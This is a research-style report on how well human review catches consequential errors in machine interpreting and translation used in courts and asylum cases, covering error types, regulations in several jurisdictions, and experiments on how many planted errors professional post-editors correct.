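# Human review of machine interpreting and translation in legal proceedings: does it catch the errors that matter?

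## What is machine interpreting, and which of its errors matter in a legal case?

Machine interpreting is the automatic translation of speech while people are speaking, delivered as a synthetic voice or as captions on a screen. Machine translation is the automatic translation of written text, such as a court form, a contract or an asylum statement. Courts, immigration agencies and legal aid offices use these tools mainly because they are cheap and there are not enough human interpreters for every case.

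The usual safeguard is human review. In *Machine Translation*, a guide from the US National Center for State Courts, Spulak (2025) advises courts not to use machines for courtroom exchanges and to have a professional legal translator review any machine draft of a form, instruction or transcript. How useful this review is depends on which errors the machine makes and what the reviewer can compare its output with.

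### How a misheard word becomes a false answer

Most commercial systems work as a chain of separate programs, which engineers call a cascade. In the usual design, described in *SpeechT* (2025), a speech recognition program transcribes the speech in the speaker's language, and a machine translation program translates the transcript into the listener's language. A third program may then read the translation aloud; otherwise, the listener gets captions. Developers like this design because they can tune each part separately and use a translation program built for law. But the translation depends on the accuracy of the transcript, which omits tone of voice altogether (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, *Hearing to Translate*, 2025).

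In an invented example, a lawyer asks a Spanish-speaking witness whether she saw the defendant, and she answers "No lo vi esa noche" ("I did not see him that night"). The room is noisy, and the recognition program outputs "Yo lo vi esa noche". Only one consonant has changed, but the result is ordinary Spanish for "I saw him that night". The translation program receives only those five words, without the sound or the sight of the witness shaking her head, and translates them correctly. A synthetic voice reads out "I saw him that night" in an even tone, and the judge hears a grammatical sentence that answers the question.

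Two of the three programs worked correctly here, which makes the error hard to find. A bilingual reviewer who compares the English with the Spanish transcript will see that they match. Only someone who heard the witness or plays back a recording can catch the error.

Real systems fail in much the same way. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared five commercial systems, as they stood in February 2026, with 26 human interpreters working from English into Chinese. Both interpreted a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In the interview, Amodei mentions "engineering leads" who no longer write code. One system transcribed this as "engineering leaks", and its Chinese output described a leak of engineering information and included a question about who was responsible.

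Two experienced interpreters then checked each of the machines' major errors against the transcript on the screen. In the prepared speech, between 62.5% and 87.9% of each system's major errors came from a speech recognition mistake visible there. In the interview, the shares were 94.4% and 83.3% for the two weakest systems, but only 18.2% and 27.3% for two of the stronger ones. When these stronger systems made a major error, they had usually recognized the words correctly but got the meaning wrong. For instance, four of the five systems took "march", in the sense of steady progress, for the month.

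So a reviewer would need to compare the recording with the transcript and the transcript with the translation. The figures should be read with care, because the raters could see only what each product displayed, which may not be the text it translated from. Testimony is closer to the interview than to the speech, since people answer questions without a script. But neither recording comes from a legal setting, both speakers have standard accents, and the figures cover only one language pair, English–Chinese.

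Some newer systems, called direct systems, use a single model to translate speech without a separate transcript. The latest kind, the speech LLM, adds an audio component to a large language model like those behind ChatGPT. Papi and colleagues tested six speech LLMs against sixteen other systems, in conditions that included noise, regional accents and hesitant speech. Chains were the most reliable overall, though the newest speech LLMs matched or beat them in some settings. The comparison left out models above 32 billion parameters, and so the largest commercial ones. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reports a result that favours the direct design. On one set of recordings, a speech LLM scored 0.838 on an automatic quality measure while a three-program chain fell to 0.646, a drop the paper attributes to errors passing along the chain.

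Direct systems can still mishear speech. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) examined speech LLMs and found that a literal transcript forms in their internal states, and that the models need it to produce their answers. Billa concludes that in most current uses they behave like chains that cost more to run. They did better than ordinary chains on clean audio, but up to 7.6% worse when noise was as loud as the speech. In court, a direct system may also leave no transcript for anyone to inspect.

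### Live speech, written text and what a "check" means

A reviewer can reread a written translation, compare it with the original and look up terms over several days. In a hearing, the original words are gone once the witness has spoken, and the lawyer's next question builds on whatever the lawyer understood. The captioning systems in Ding's study also rewrote their on-screen text while the speaker was still talking. Ding scored only the final version, but a judge may already have acted on an earlier one.

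Human interpreters also adapt to the situation in the room, which current software mostly does not do. An interpreter who is unsure of a word, for example, can ask the witness to repeat it. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, describes speech translation systems as accurate but static, because they do not adapt in this way.

Several different activities go by the name of human review, and they are easy to confuse:

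- Post-editing means correcting machine output against the original text. The post-editor starts from the machine's wording and changes what is wrong.
- Revision means that a second qualified person compares a finished translation with the original. The first version may be a translator's own work or a post-edited draft.
- Certification of a translation is a signed statement, usually by the translator, that it is complete and accurate. The signature puts someone's name behind the text, but it does not show that anyone took a second look.

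People also use "certified" to describe an interpreter's qualifications. Spulak uses "qualified court interpreter" for someone who holds a certification in legal interpreting, and warns that bilingual court staff may not have the same command of legal terms and procedure. A machine translation that no qualified person has compared with the original is unedited output, even if a clerk has read it and corrected the grammar.

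A translator can check a machine translation by comparing the two written texts. An interpreter in the room can listen to both the witness and the machine, much as a check interpreter now listens to a first interpreter and raises errors. A judge or lawyer who does not know the language has only the output, and can notice only what looks odd in it. The party knows what she meant to say but often cannot read the machine's version.

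That last gap can go unnoticed for a whole conversation. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI, Machine Translation, and Access to Justice* describes a February 2025 talk by Cristina Llop, a legal expert who reviewed live machine-translated exchanges between legal services staff and the people they were helping. Often staff were missing key facts while both sides believed that they were exchanging information.

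### The errors that can change a case

A consequential error is a mistranslation that could change a right, a duty, a finding of fact or a person's decision in a case. Translation researchers use a similar category, the major error. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of Buddhist texts in Pali, counts as major any error that materially changes the meaning, leaves out essential content, reverses a negative, attributes an action to the wrong person, adds unsupported content or mishandles an important term. Most of that list would work for a court unchanged. However, a major error is defined by its effect on the text, whereas whether an error is consequential depends on the dispute. For example, translating "I" as "we" is harmless in a description of breakfast but can decide a claim that depends on whether the speaker was alone.

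Lost negation is the simplest kind, as when "I did not see him" becomes "I saw him" in the invented testimony above. A system can also add a negative where it doesn't belong. In Ding's interview, the guest says "thank you for having me" and the host replies "Not at all". One system merged the two turns, and its Chinese output gave thanks for not having had to attend in person. None of the five products separated speakers in its output, which is a serious limitation for proceedings such as cross-examination that are full of short questions and answers.

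A wrong number or date usually looks as plausible as the right one. Spulak gives the example of a mistranslated hearing date, where the person misses the hearing and may lose by default or face arrest. In Sunak's speech, a computation takes 200 seconds, but one system's output gave 100.

Errors about which person is meant often come from grammar. Spanish "su" can mean his, her, their or your, and Llop found that machine translations of restraining-order papers left it unclear who was accusing whom. "Me maltrata" can mean "he mistreats me" or "she mistreats me", but the software defaulted to "he". Ordinary vocabulary can cause these errors too. Futurism reported that an asylum seeker called her abusive father "mi jefe", a colloquial term for a father, and her translation app rendered it literally as "my boss". Her claim then identified the wrong man as her abuser, and she lost the case.

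Wrong legal terms make up much of Llop's list. "Trial" often came out as "test", and "warrant" as "court order", which hides the danger of arrest. One translation described a person charged with battery as loaded with a case of batteries. Spulak reports that staff of the National Center for State Courts watched a pilot tool routinely translate "court" as a sports court, and that the employees running it could not see the problem because they did not speak the target language. A reader of that language would have reason to question the absurd mistakes, but not "court order" for "warrant".

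Machine interpreting tends to invent content rather than omit it. An omission might drop the words "after he threatened me" from a statement. Such losses were common among the human interpreters in Ding's study, while the systems kept nearly everything but distorted some of it. The engineering "leak" is an example of an invented statement. The difference matters for review because, as Ding points out, an omission leaves the listener with less information, but a distortion supplies wrong information that nothing in the output marks as wrong.

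### Asylum files

The best-known legal cases come from the American asylum system, and most of the reporting dates from 2023. *Lost in translation* (2023), an article from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, Context, that Business Day reprinted that September, describes names turned into months of the year, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns. One of its cases involved speech. A Brazilian man who could not read or write filled in his asylum papers in detention by speaking into a tablet app that translated the recording. The form that reached the court had the wrong city and state and, according to the translator who later helped him, reversed sentences. She believes his first attempts at release were rejected because of these errors.

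The most often retold case involves a pronoun. Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation*, drawing on the news site Rest of World, describes a Pashto-speaking refugee who said in her interviews that she had gone through an event alone. A translation tool changed "I" to "we" in her written statement. The judge saw that the two accounts did not match and rejected her claim. In OPB's *Lost in translation*, a television interview from May 2023, a translator tells nearly the same story about a text in Dari, another Afghan language, so these may be two cases or one that changed in the retelling.

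Asylum decisions depend heavily on whether an applicant's accounts agree, so an error in one small word can do great harm. But the reports give little evidence of how often such errors occur. Many of them come through Respond Crisis Translation, a collective whose translators repair such files and so have a stake in the issue. Its founder told Context that one of its translators estimated that 40% of his Afghan cases had machine translation problems.

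Browning (2026), in the Rutgers Law Review, still lists faulty AI translations among the risks in asylum claims, visa applications and deportation proceedings. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* says that denials over false "inconsistencies" continue, but the 655 evaluations it presents tested how chatbots answer refugees' questions in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish, not how well AI translates legal documents.

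### Current systems, and what an average leaves out

On written legal text, the best recent models seem much better than the apps in those stories. *Large language models in high-stakes Arabic-to-English legal translation* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 on 100 recurrent terms from Palestinian criminal judgments, each given in its full sentence. Two accredited translators graded the results. ChatGPT made no critical errors, while DeepSeek distorted notably more concepts. This is encouraging for one model's translation of written terms in context, but the study does not cover dates, pronouns or negatives across a whole judgment, let alone the speech of a frightened witness in a noisy room.

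Other tests report overall scores. Singh et al. (2025) used a range of systems to translate 5,000 English legal sentences into Hindi, then ranked the systems on six automatic measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 were among the leaders. Such rankings help a buyer choose a product, but they provide very little information about consequential errors.

A 200-sentence transcript can have a high average score even if one sentence has lost its "not". If the other 199 sentences are perfect and score 100, and this one scores zero, the average is 99.5. Many automatic measures would score the sentence higher than zero because they reward overlap with a correct version, and every word of "He did sign the lease" also appears in "He did not sign the lease". If it scores 85, the average rises to 99.925. A transcript with a few clumsy phrases and no false statement could easily score lower.

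Scoring by human experts softens the problem without removing it. *TransLaw* (2025), a study of machine translation of Hong Kong judgments, combines the experts' marks in a formula:

I = 0.6A + 0.3C + 0.1S

Here A is accuracy of legal meaning, C is coherence of structure and S is style. With these weights, a six-point gain in coherence offsets a three-point loss in legal accuracy. Translation researchers often separate fluency, how natural a translation reads, from adequacy, how fully it keeps the meaning of the original. In a combined score, a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other.

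Ding's error counts show the same thing. The study's score is the number of major errors plus one fifth of the number of minor ones. On one half of the prepared speech, the best machine and one of the stronger interpreters scored nearly the same, at 7.0 and 6.6. The interpreter had made two major omissions, no major distortions and many minor omissions. The machine had made four major distortions, one major omission and no minor omissions. To know whether review works, a court therefore needs a count of each kind of error and the detection rate for each kind, meaning the share of known errors that a reviewer finds and corrects.

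## Which rules require a human to check machine output?

Few American courts seem to have a binding rule on machine translation. Most rely on guidance that recommends a human check but describes the reviewer's task vaguely. Useful points of comparison between these documents are who must review the output, what qualification that person needs, whether the reviewer compares the output with the original, and whether anyone measures the result.

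### Guidance for American courts

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars recipients of federal money, including state courts, from discriminating on the basis of national origin. The US Justice Department interprets this as requiring courts to give people who speak little English meaningful access to their services. In 2011 guidance cited by Spulak, the department's Civil Rights Division strongly discourages agencies from relying on machine translation alone, even with a disclaimer. An agency that uses it anyway should have "a qualified language professional" check that the text conveys the right message. This check requires reading the original, though the guidance does not say so.

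Some courts have nevertheless relied on disclaimers. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, published a sample notice for court websites in 2016. It warns readers that Google Translate can make mistakes and suggests that they check with the court, a self-help center or a lawyer, which leaves any checking up to them.

More recent federal texts also call for human review. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from legal aid and community groups to the Judicial Council, lists several of them. A December 2025 guide from the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, rules out machine translation without qualified human review. In May 2026, the US Commission on Civil Rights recommended that stakeholders or a qualified proofreader review translations for accuracy and a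 suitable level of formality. Checking accuracy requires the original text as well as the translation, so a community member who reads only the Vietnamese version can judge whether it sounds too stiff but would not know that a hearing date had changed.

Spulak's guide for the National Center for State Courts is stricter about the reviewer, who must be a professional legal translator. Spulak also wants each jurisdiction to have a policy on how it will review machine translations for quality, store inputs and outputs for later audit, and take complaints about errors. A court that followed this advice would have the records it needs to count the machine's errors, but it might never test whether its reviewers catch them.

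The guide allows unreviewed output for brief exchanges outside the courtroom, such as directions to the bathroom or a referral to a legal aid office. Staff have to notice when a simple question turns into a legal one, which can happen quickly. Spulak advises caution even when someone asks where to file court papers, because a wrong answer could have legal consequences.

### Ohio and Wisconsin

A binding Ohio Supreme Court rule that took effect on 13 November 2025 prohibits courts from using AI to translate substantive legal writings, according to Court News Ohio's *Supreme Court Adopts Changes to Court Interpreter Rules* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Justices Allow Courts to Use AI for Some Interpretations* (2025) gives legal forms, orders and lists of probation conditions as examples. The ban has no exception for output that a translator has corrected, so an Ohio court apparently could not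 use a machine draft of a form even in the way Spulak recommends.

The rule also bans AI interpreting in any substantive legal proceeding, whether the output is speech or captions. To explain the ban, an Ohio court official, Romero, told the public radio station WYSO (2025) that a defendant might think he was pleading to the theft of a toolbox and then hear from the device that it was a dump truck.

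The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Amendments to the Rules of Superintendence for the Courts of Ohio* (2025), a draft that the court put out for comment, provides for human review only of the remaining material, such as signs, opening hours and general web pages. A court "may" review these translations for accuracy and completeness "when possible", using a qualified translator or a proficient native speaker of the language. The review is therefore optional, and the draft does not require the native speaker to read English well enough to compare the two versions.

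Ohio therefore relies on review only where an error would do little harm. This is consistent, but it depends on sorting texts correctly. The draft counts websites and chatbots as non-substantive as long as they do not touch on a litigant's rights. But a court's website may tell people how long they have to answer a lawsuit, and people can ask a chatbot anything. Someone therefore has to decide page by page, or even answer by answer, whether the text touches on those rights. The drafters added that the rule may change as the technology advances. Ohio has also moved many of its court rules since July 2026, so this one may now have a different number.

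By contrast, the Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 292* (2025) would have let courts use AI and similar translation tools in any civil or criminal case, either alongside an interpreter or instead of one. A court could have replaced the interpreter without asking the person to waive the right to one. The bill did not require anyone to review the output, keep a record of it or test the system first. The witness who said "No lo vi" could have testified at a criminal trial with nobody in the room who understood both her words and the machine's English.

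Supporters argued that the bill would widen access in a state where judges had to delay hearings for lack of interpreters. According to Slator's *Proposed Wisconsin Bill Could See Courts Introduce AI Interpreting and Translation*, one sponsor called it the first step in a pilot program, and counties that preferred human interpreters could have kept them. The civil liberties group ACLU of Wisconsin opposed the bill, arguing that errors and privacy breaches would threaten due process and the right to a fair trial. The bill failed on 23 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Slator's *Wisconsin Bill Proposes English as State Language, and Allows AI Court Interpreting* reports that a second Wisconsin bill, also without a framework for oversight, would have let state agencies replace interpreters with AI translation.

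### Health care, the European Union and Kerala

American health programs are subject to a kind of regulation that most courts lack. Under 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The regulation does not cover courts, but nearly every court order would meet at least one of these conditions. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed the regulation as current in July 2026.

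Under an earlier, more specific statement by the US health department, Slator reported, automated translation met the legal duty only if a qualified translator had "reviewed the translation for accuracy and edited it as needed". That is close to post-editing. The current text requires a review but contains no mention of corrections or the source text. Most hospitals probably expect reviewers to fix the errors they find, but a hospital that only had a translator skim the output could argue that it had complied.

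The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the only law covered here that mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when there is evidence against it. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of this tendency. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires an overseer of a translation system to know both languages.

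It is also doubtful whether these duties would cover translation. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and systems that help officials examine asylum applications. Translation is not listed. Article 6 also exempts systems that perform only a preparatory task, which weakens the argument that translation is covered because a translated statement helps an official examine a claim. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task, on the assumption that such tasks pose very little risk to the later assessment.

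That assumption fits asylum cases badly. According to press reports, the refugee whose "I" became "we" lost her claim because of that one pronoun in an initial document. Machine interpreting at an asylum interview is harder to classify, since the interview is neither a document nor merely preparatory. The duties for Annex III uses do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

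In 2025, the Kerala High Court in India adopted a policy on AI tools in the state's district courts. It requires a qualified translator or a judge to verify AI translations. Courts must also record each use of an AI tool and how a person verified the result. Having a judge check translations makes more sense in Kerala than it would in Ohio, because many Kerala judges read both English and Malayalam, the state's main language.

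| Rule | Who reviews | Required qualification | Comparison with the original | Records or measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department guidance (2011) | A language professional | "Qualified" | Implied | None specified |
| Spulak's guide (2025) | A translator | Professional legal translator | Implied | Quality reviews of output; stored inputs and outputs |
| Ohio's rule (2025), low-risk text only | A translator or native speaker, when possible | Qualified translator, or proficiency in the target language | Not specified | None specified |
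| Wisconsin's bill (failed in 2026) | Nobody | None | None | None |
| US health regulation | A translator | "Qualified" | Not specified | None specified |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | A person chosen by the user organization | Competence, training and authority | Not specified | System logs |
| Kerala's policy (2025) | A translator or judge | Qualified translator, or judicial office | Not specified | A record of how a person verified each result |

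None of these texts requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers miss. Ohio and Spulak's guide rule out machine interpreting in hearings, while the Wisconsin bill would have allowed it unconditionally. None of the texts describes how a person could check the machine's output while a witness is still talking.

### What Orange County measures

The Superior Court of Orange County, California, does more than most of these rules require. It has customized Microsoft's Azure translator for court use and calls the result the Court Application for Translation (CAT). Runyon's *AI in court translation* describes the process, based on a webinar with Blanca Escobedo, the court's deputy chief operations officer. Staff trained CAT on court terms, starting with Spanish and Vietnamese, and run it on the court's own computers behind a firewall. Certified translators then review and score each output.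 According to the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*, the court also tracks errors to improve the system and puts a disclaimer on translated documents.

The reviewers rated 80% of the Spanish translations usable without changes, while 17% needed minor corrections and 3% contained major errors. Of the Vietnamese translations, 57% were usable without changes, 39% needed minor corrections and 4% contained major errors. Runyon attributes the gap to the larger supply of Spanish training material. The two languages differed mostly in the share needing minor corrections, and their shares with major errors were close.

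These percentages show how the machine did in the reviewers' judgment. They cannot show how the reviewers did, because a major error that a reviewer overlooks goes into the count as a usable translation or a minor correction. If the reviewers raise no false alarms, the relation is simple:

p = m / d

If reviewers mark 3% of translations as having a major error and make no mistakes, the true share is also 3%. If they recognize only half of the translations with major errors, the true share is 6%, and three in every hundred translations go out with a major error that nobody noticed. The court could estimate the share that reviewers recognize by inserting known errors into some translations before review, or by having a second team check a sample without seeing the first team's scores. Neither Runyon nor the National Center for State Courts mentions such a test.

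Longer translations are also more likely to contain a major error. The first phase covered mainly educational materials and video scripts, which the court considers low-risk. Later phases are to include reports on juveniles that often run to more than 100 pages. If one page in a hundred contains a major error and the errors occur independently, the chance that a 100-page report contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Runyon gives neither the number of translations behind the published scores nor their length, so it may be possible to infer very little about those reports from the 3% figure.

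The courts defend the program on practical grounds. Florencia Russ, a certified translator who spoke at the webinar, said that without a translator or interpreter a hearing may be delayed, leaving people in uncertainty for longer. Escobedo reported lower spending and much faster turnaround. The State Justice Institute's *Navigating AI in Court Translation* adds that combining the machine with certified reviewers has improved accuracy and sped up cases. The institute, which also funded Spulak's guide, gives no figures for these claims and does not explain what it compared the accuracy with. Still, Orange County has certified people review every output and keeps count of what they find, which is more than the health regulation requires of a hospital.

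### The dispute in California

Other California courts used the CA Court Translator, an app the Judicial Council launched in about 2020. It transcribes speech or takes typed text, and translates it in real time. The app was officially a pilot, but at least 32 county courts used it at some point between 2020 and 2026, at counters, clerks' windows and self-help centers. The California Rural Legal Assistance letter of 4 August 2026 draws on records that legal aid advocates had been requesting from the Council and 13 county courts since December 2023. In those records, court staff complained that the app misheard people, picked up nearby voices and mistranslated legal terms.

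In one exchange, a speech recognition error carried through into the translation. Someone at a court told the app in Spanish about a DUI (driving under the influence) charge and said that a lawyer was asking for the final document. The app transcribed "DUI" as "DIU", the usual Spanish abbreviation for an intrauterine contraceptive device, so the clerk's English version read "I have an IUD", followed by a muddled phrase about paperwork.

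The clerk asked what paperwork the person wanted and whether the case was new or old. The person tried again, explaining that they needed the document as proof of payment while their "papeles" were in process. A human translator who later translated the exchange for the letter took this to mean immigration papers. The app again produced "IUD" instead of "DUI" and referred only to "the process of paperwork". The clerk replied that the court had no cases for this person. It is unclear whether the clerk understood that the question was about a DUI.

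In another exchange, from about December 2021, a person typed "diguay", which is roughly how "DUI" sounds to a Spanish speaker. The app left the word unchanged. The person had apparently been cited for driving without a license and was trying to explain that, because of the DUI, they could not get one for another three months. The clerk seems to have missed this and typed a deadline for producing the license as "by 1:17 this date". The app rendered 1:17 as a time of day, so the person may not have known which date the clerk meant.

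In the best-known example, a staff member's instructions were translated as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever", according to Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles' *Advocates call on CA Judicial Council to suspend automated translations* (2026). This press release accompanied a letter in which 35 organizations asked the Council to suspend automated translation in the state's courts and to carry out in full the language access plan it adopted in 2015. The organizations also report that a self-help office in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence an English restraining-order packet and told her to complete it with Google Translate, so the court was relying on a translation it had not produced.

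These examples are good evidence of what can go wrong at a counter when nobody reviews the output. They do not show how often it goes wrong, because advocates selected them from a larger set of records and at least one is almost five years old. They also provide little evidence about Orange County's system, which translates documents and has certified reviewers. Suspending all automated translation would stop both that system and the unreviewed use at counters.

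Both sides support qualified human review, despite the call for a suspension. Norma Ventura of California Rural Legal Assistance named it as a safeguard that would protect equal access, and Orange County presents it as the core of its program. The organizations want protections for machine translation comparable to those in an existing California rule and a related standard on generative AI, which direct judges and court staff to verify the accuracy of AI output and correct errors. But a clerk who does not read Spanish cannot verify a Spanish translation, so the new rule would have to specify who checks it.

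The Judicial Council does not appear to have replied publicly. Its language access subcommittee met on 5 August, the day after the letter, but machine translation was not on the agenda. The Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2026) includes a survey of 54 courts, which found fewer than ten complaints about language access statewide in the 2024–25 fiscal year. This low count may not mean that the app caused little trouble, because people complain about errors they have noticed, and in the DUI exchanges neither the clerk nor the person at the counter may have known that the app had got anything wrong. On 19 August, in California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026), the same coalition repeated its call for a suspension and added a warning about insufficient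 oversight.

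## How many serious errors do professional translators catch?

In the two most relevant experiments, professional translators corrected 44% and 62.5% of the serious errors that researchers had planted in machine translations. With software that highlighted suspect words, they corrected between 60% and 91%. Everyone in both experiments knew both languages and had the original text on the screen, which is more than most court rules require of a reviewer.

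A seeded error is one that researchers insert on purpose. Seeding avoids the weakness in Orange County's figures, because a researcher who plants 13 errors knows that there were 13 to find. But it is somewhat less realistic, since a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than one the machine would have made.

### Thirteen planted errors in Italian and Dutch

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, asked 24 freelance translators to correct machine translations of the same English texts. Half the translators worked on the Italian versions and half on the Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and posts from Mastodon and Reddit. All the translators were native speakers of the language they were correcting, and almost all had more than two years of professional experience.

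The raw translations came from NLLB, an open model built by Meta. Before handing them out, the researchers planted 13 critical errors, the same ones in both languages. They removed a negation, swapped numbers, reversed the meaning of a verb and corrupted several acronyms, among other things.

Six of the translators, three per language, worked on plain text. The other 18 saw highlights on words that might be wrong. Most such highlighting relies on quality estimation, software that scores a translation or marks suspect words in it without a correct version to compare it with. Six translators saw highlights from xCOMET, a program trained on errors that humans had annotated. Another six saw highlights based on a measure of the translation model's uncertainty about each word. For the last six, the researchers built highlights from the edits of other professional translators, to estimate how useful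 the technique could be if the software were very good.

The table gives the percentage of translators who corrected each error. Each column includes only six people, so each person accounts for about 17 percentage points.

| Planted error | No highlights | Highlights from other translators' edits | Highlights from model uncertainty | xCOMET highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed negation | 50 | 33 | 33 | 50 |
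| Swapped numbers | 17 | 50 | 33 | 67 |
| Wrong number | 67 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Reversed verb | 67 | 83 | 67 | 83 |
| Wrong name | 50 | 83 | 67 | 83 |
| Name translated literally | 50 | 50 | 83 | 67 |
| Title translated literally | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong term | 67 | 50 | 83 | 83 |
| Added content | 100 | 100 | 83 | 50 |
| Wrong acronym | 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Two wrong acronyms in one sentence (each) | 0 | 58 | 50 | 25 |
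| Wrong acronym in another text | 17 | 33 | 17 | 33 |
| **All 13 errors** | **44** | **63** | **60** | **60** |

The top row is the most worrying for a court because half of the unaided translators missed the removed negation. Highlights did not help. Both xCOMET and the uncertainty method marked the passage in both languages, but only five of the 12 translators who had these highlights fixed the error. Highlights can only mark words that are present, which may make them poor at showing that a word is missing. Still, this is one sentence in one text, and four of the six unaided translators caught the reversed verb, which also turned a statement into its opposite.

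The acronyms lower the unaided average considerably. The six unaided translators each had four wrong acronyms to correct, and together they made only one of the 24 possible corrections. On the other nine errors, they made 33 of 54, or 61%. Whether the overall average or the 61% is the better guide depends on the document. A medical abstract is full of acronyms that a general translator has no reason to know. Court papers have fewer, but the switch from "DUI" to "DIU" derailed the conversation at the California counter.

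Acronyms also account for much of the benefit of highlighting. Compared with the unaided group, the three groups with highlights made 41 more corrections between them, and 24 of those were to acronyms. This makes sense if people do not look at an acronym until a highlight draws their attention to it.

Highlighting an error did not ensure that translators corrected it. The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 errors in both languages, yet its users left 31 of 78 instances (40%) uncorrected. xCOMET highlighted only about six in ten errors, and its users did equally well. The uncertainty highlights covered roughly a sixth of the Italian text and a fifth of the Dutch, so translators had little reason to think that any particular highlight marked a serious error.

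The highlights built from other translators' edits are a further clue to what unaided professionals catch. In a preliminary round, three more professionals per language corrected the texts, and a passage was highlighted only if at least two of them had changed it. Eleven of the 13 planted errors were highlighted in Dutch, but only five in Italian. If these translators saw the planted errors, as the order of the steps suggests, then most of the errors in the Italian texts were missed by at least two of the three. The removed negation was one of the two errors not highlighted in Dutch.

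### Sixteen planted errors at Leiden

In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) at Leiden University ran a smaller experiment with more experienced people. Eight full-time freelance translators, most with over ten years in the profession, post-edited eight 200-word texts from English into Dutch, four news and four biomedical. Each text contained two planted errors (16 in all), such as a changed negation, a serious mistranslation or a serious omission.

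Each translator worked on two texts in each of four conditions. In the first, they had no help. In the second, they saw xCOMET's highlights. The third used automatic post-editing: a language model called xTower rewrote the translation, and the researchers highlighted every place where its version differed. The fourth used the same highlights and also showed xTower's suggested wording, which the translator could accept with a click. The researchers rotated texts and conditions among the translators so that easy texts or tiredness would not favour one condition.

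The numbers in the paper need some repair before anyone can use them.

| Condition | Reported rate of correction | Number printed in the paper | Number out of 32 that fits the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | 80 | 20 |
| xCOMET highlights | 90.62% | 125 | 29 |
| Highlights from automatic post-editing | 90.62% | 125 | 29 |
| Highlights and suggested corrections | 84.37% | 121 | 27 |

Eight translators and 16 errors give 128 chances to correct an error, or 32 in each of the four conditions. The printed numbers seem to be calculated as if each condition had all 128. For example, 125 is 128 minus the three errors that translators missed with highlights. The percentages fit 32 well, and an appendix supports them. It gives overall correction rates of 79% for news and 83% for biomedical texts, which are closer to the 82% implied by the percentages than to the 88% implied by the printed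 numbers. However, the text states that translators missed seven errors when they had suggestions, which would be a correction rate of 78%, while the reported 84.37% means they missed five.

With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval is about 45% to 77% for 20 out of 32, and about 76% to 97% for 29 out of 32. So highlighting probably helped, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

Even these intervals are too narrow. The formula treats the 32 chances as independent, but each translator supplied four of them, and a translator who misses one error is more likely to miss another. If, for example, the correlation between two errors handled by the same translator were 0.2, the 32 chances would carry as much information as 32 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 20 independent ones, and the interval for the unaided rate would widen to roughly 41% to 80%. This calculation also leaves out the uncertainty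 from the choice of errors. The acronyms in the other experiment showed that a few hard items can move the average by 17 points.

I would expect a higher rate at Leiden because the texts were short, the translators took a break after each one, and they shared their screens in a recorded video meeting. The planted errors were also much denser, at ten per thousand words, compared with no more than about two per thousand in Sarti and colleagues' study, where the job stretched over two weeks. A court translator with a hundred-page file typically has neither such regular breaks nor so many errors to find, since a good machine translation may have a serious error only once in many pages. I therefore doubt that 62.5% is too low for ordinary working conditions.

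### What highlighting would achieve outside the laboratory

The 90.6% was measured with some highlights added by hand. xCOMET had marked only 11 of the 16 planted errors and xTower only 10, so van Tellingen and colleagues added the missing highlights themselves. That was a reasonable way to test whether a highlight helps a translator who sees it, but a court that bought the software would get only the highlights the software produces.

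A rough estimate for that court combines two rates. About 69% of serious errors would carry a highlight, and translators would correct 90.6% of those. The other 31% would carry none, and translators might correct these at the unaided rate of 62.5%:

0.69 × 0.906 + 0.31 × 0.625 ≈ 0.82

On these figures, real highlighting would raise the detection rate from 62.5% to about 82%, and translators would still miss roughly one serious error in five or six. With xTower's highlights, the rate would be about 80%.

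The estimate depends on the assumption that highlights do not distract people from the unmarked text. If they did, and translators caught only 40% of the unmarked errors, the overall rate would drop to about 75%. The Italian and Dutch experiment provides some evidence on this, but xCOMET failed to mark only three of the 13 errors in either language, far too few to settle the matter. Translators who saw its highlights corrected about 36% of these three errors, nearly the same as the 39% corrected by translators without highlights. The results differed more for one of the three, a passage of added content, which all six unaided translators removed but only three of the six with xCOMET did.

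Sarti and colleagues found a much smaller benefit, which is a bigger reason to doubt the 82%. Their translators corrected only 60% of the errors even when the software had marked every one. At Leiden, the marks added by hand were labelled as major errors, and the texts were short enough for a translator to consider each highlight properly. Anyone planning a court's workflow should probably treat 82% as the optimistic end of the range.

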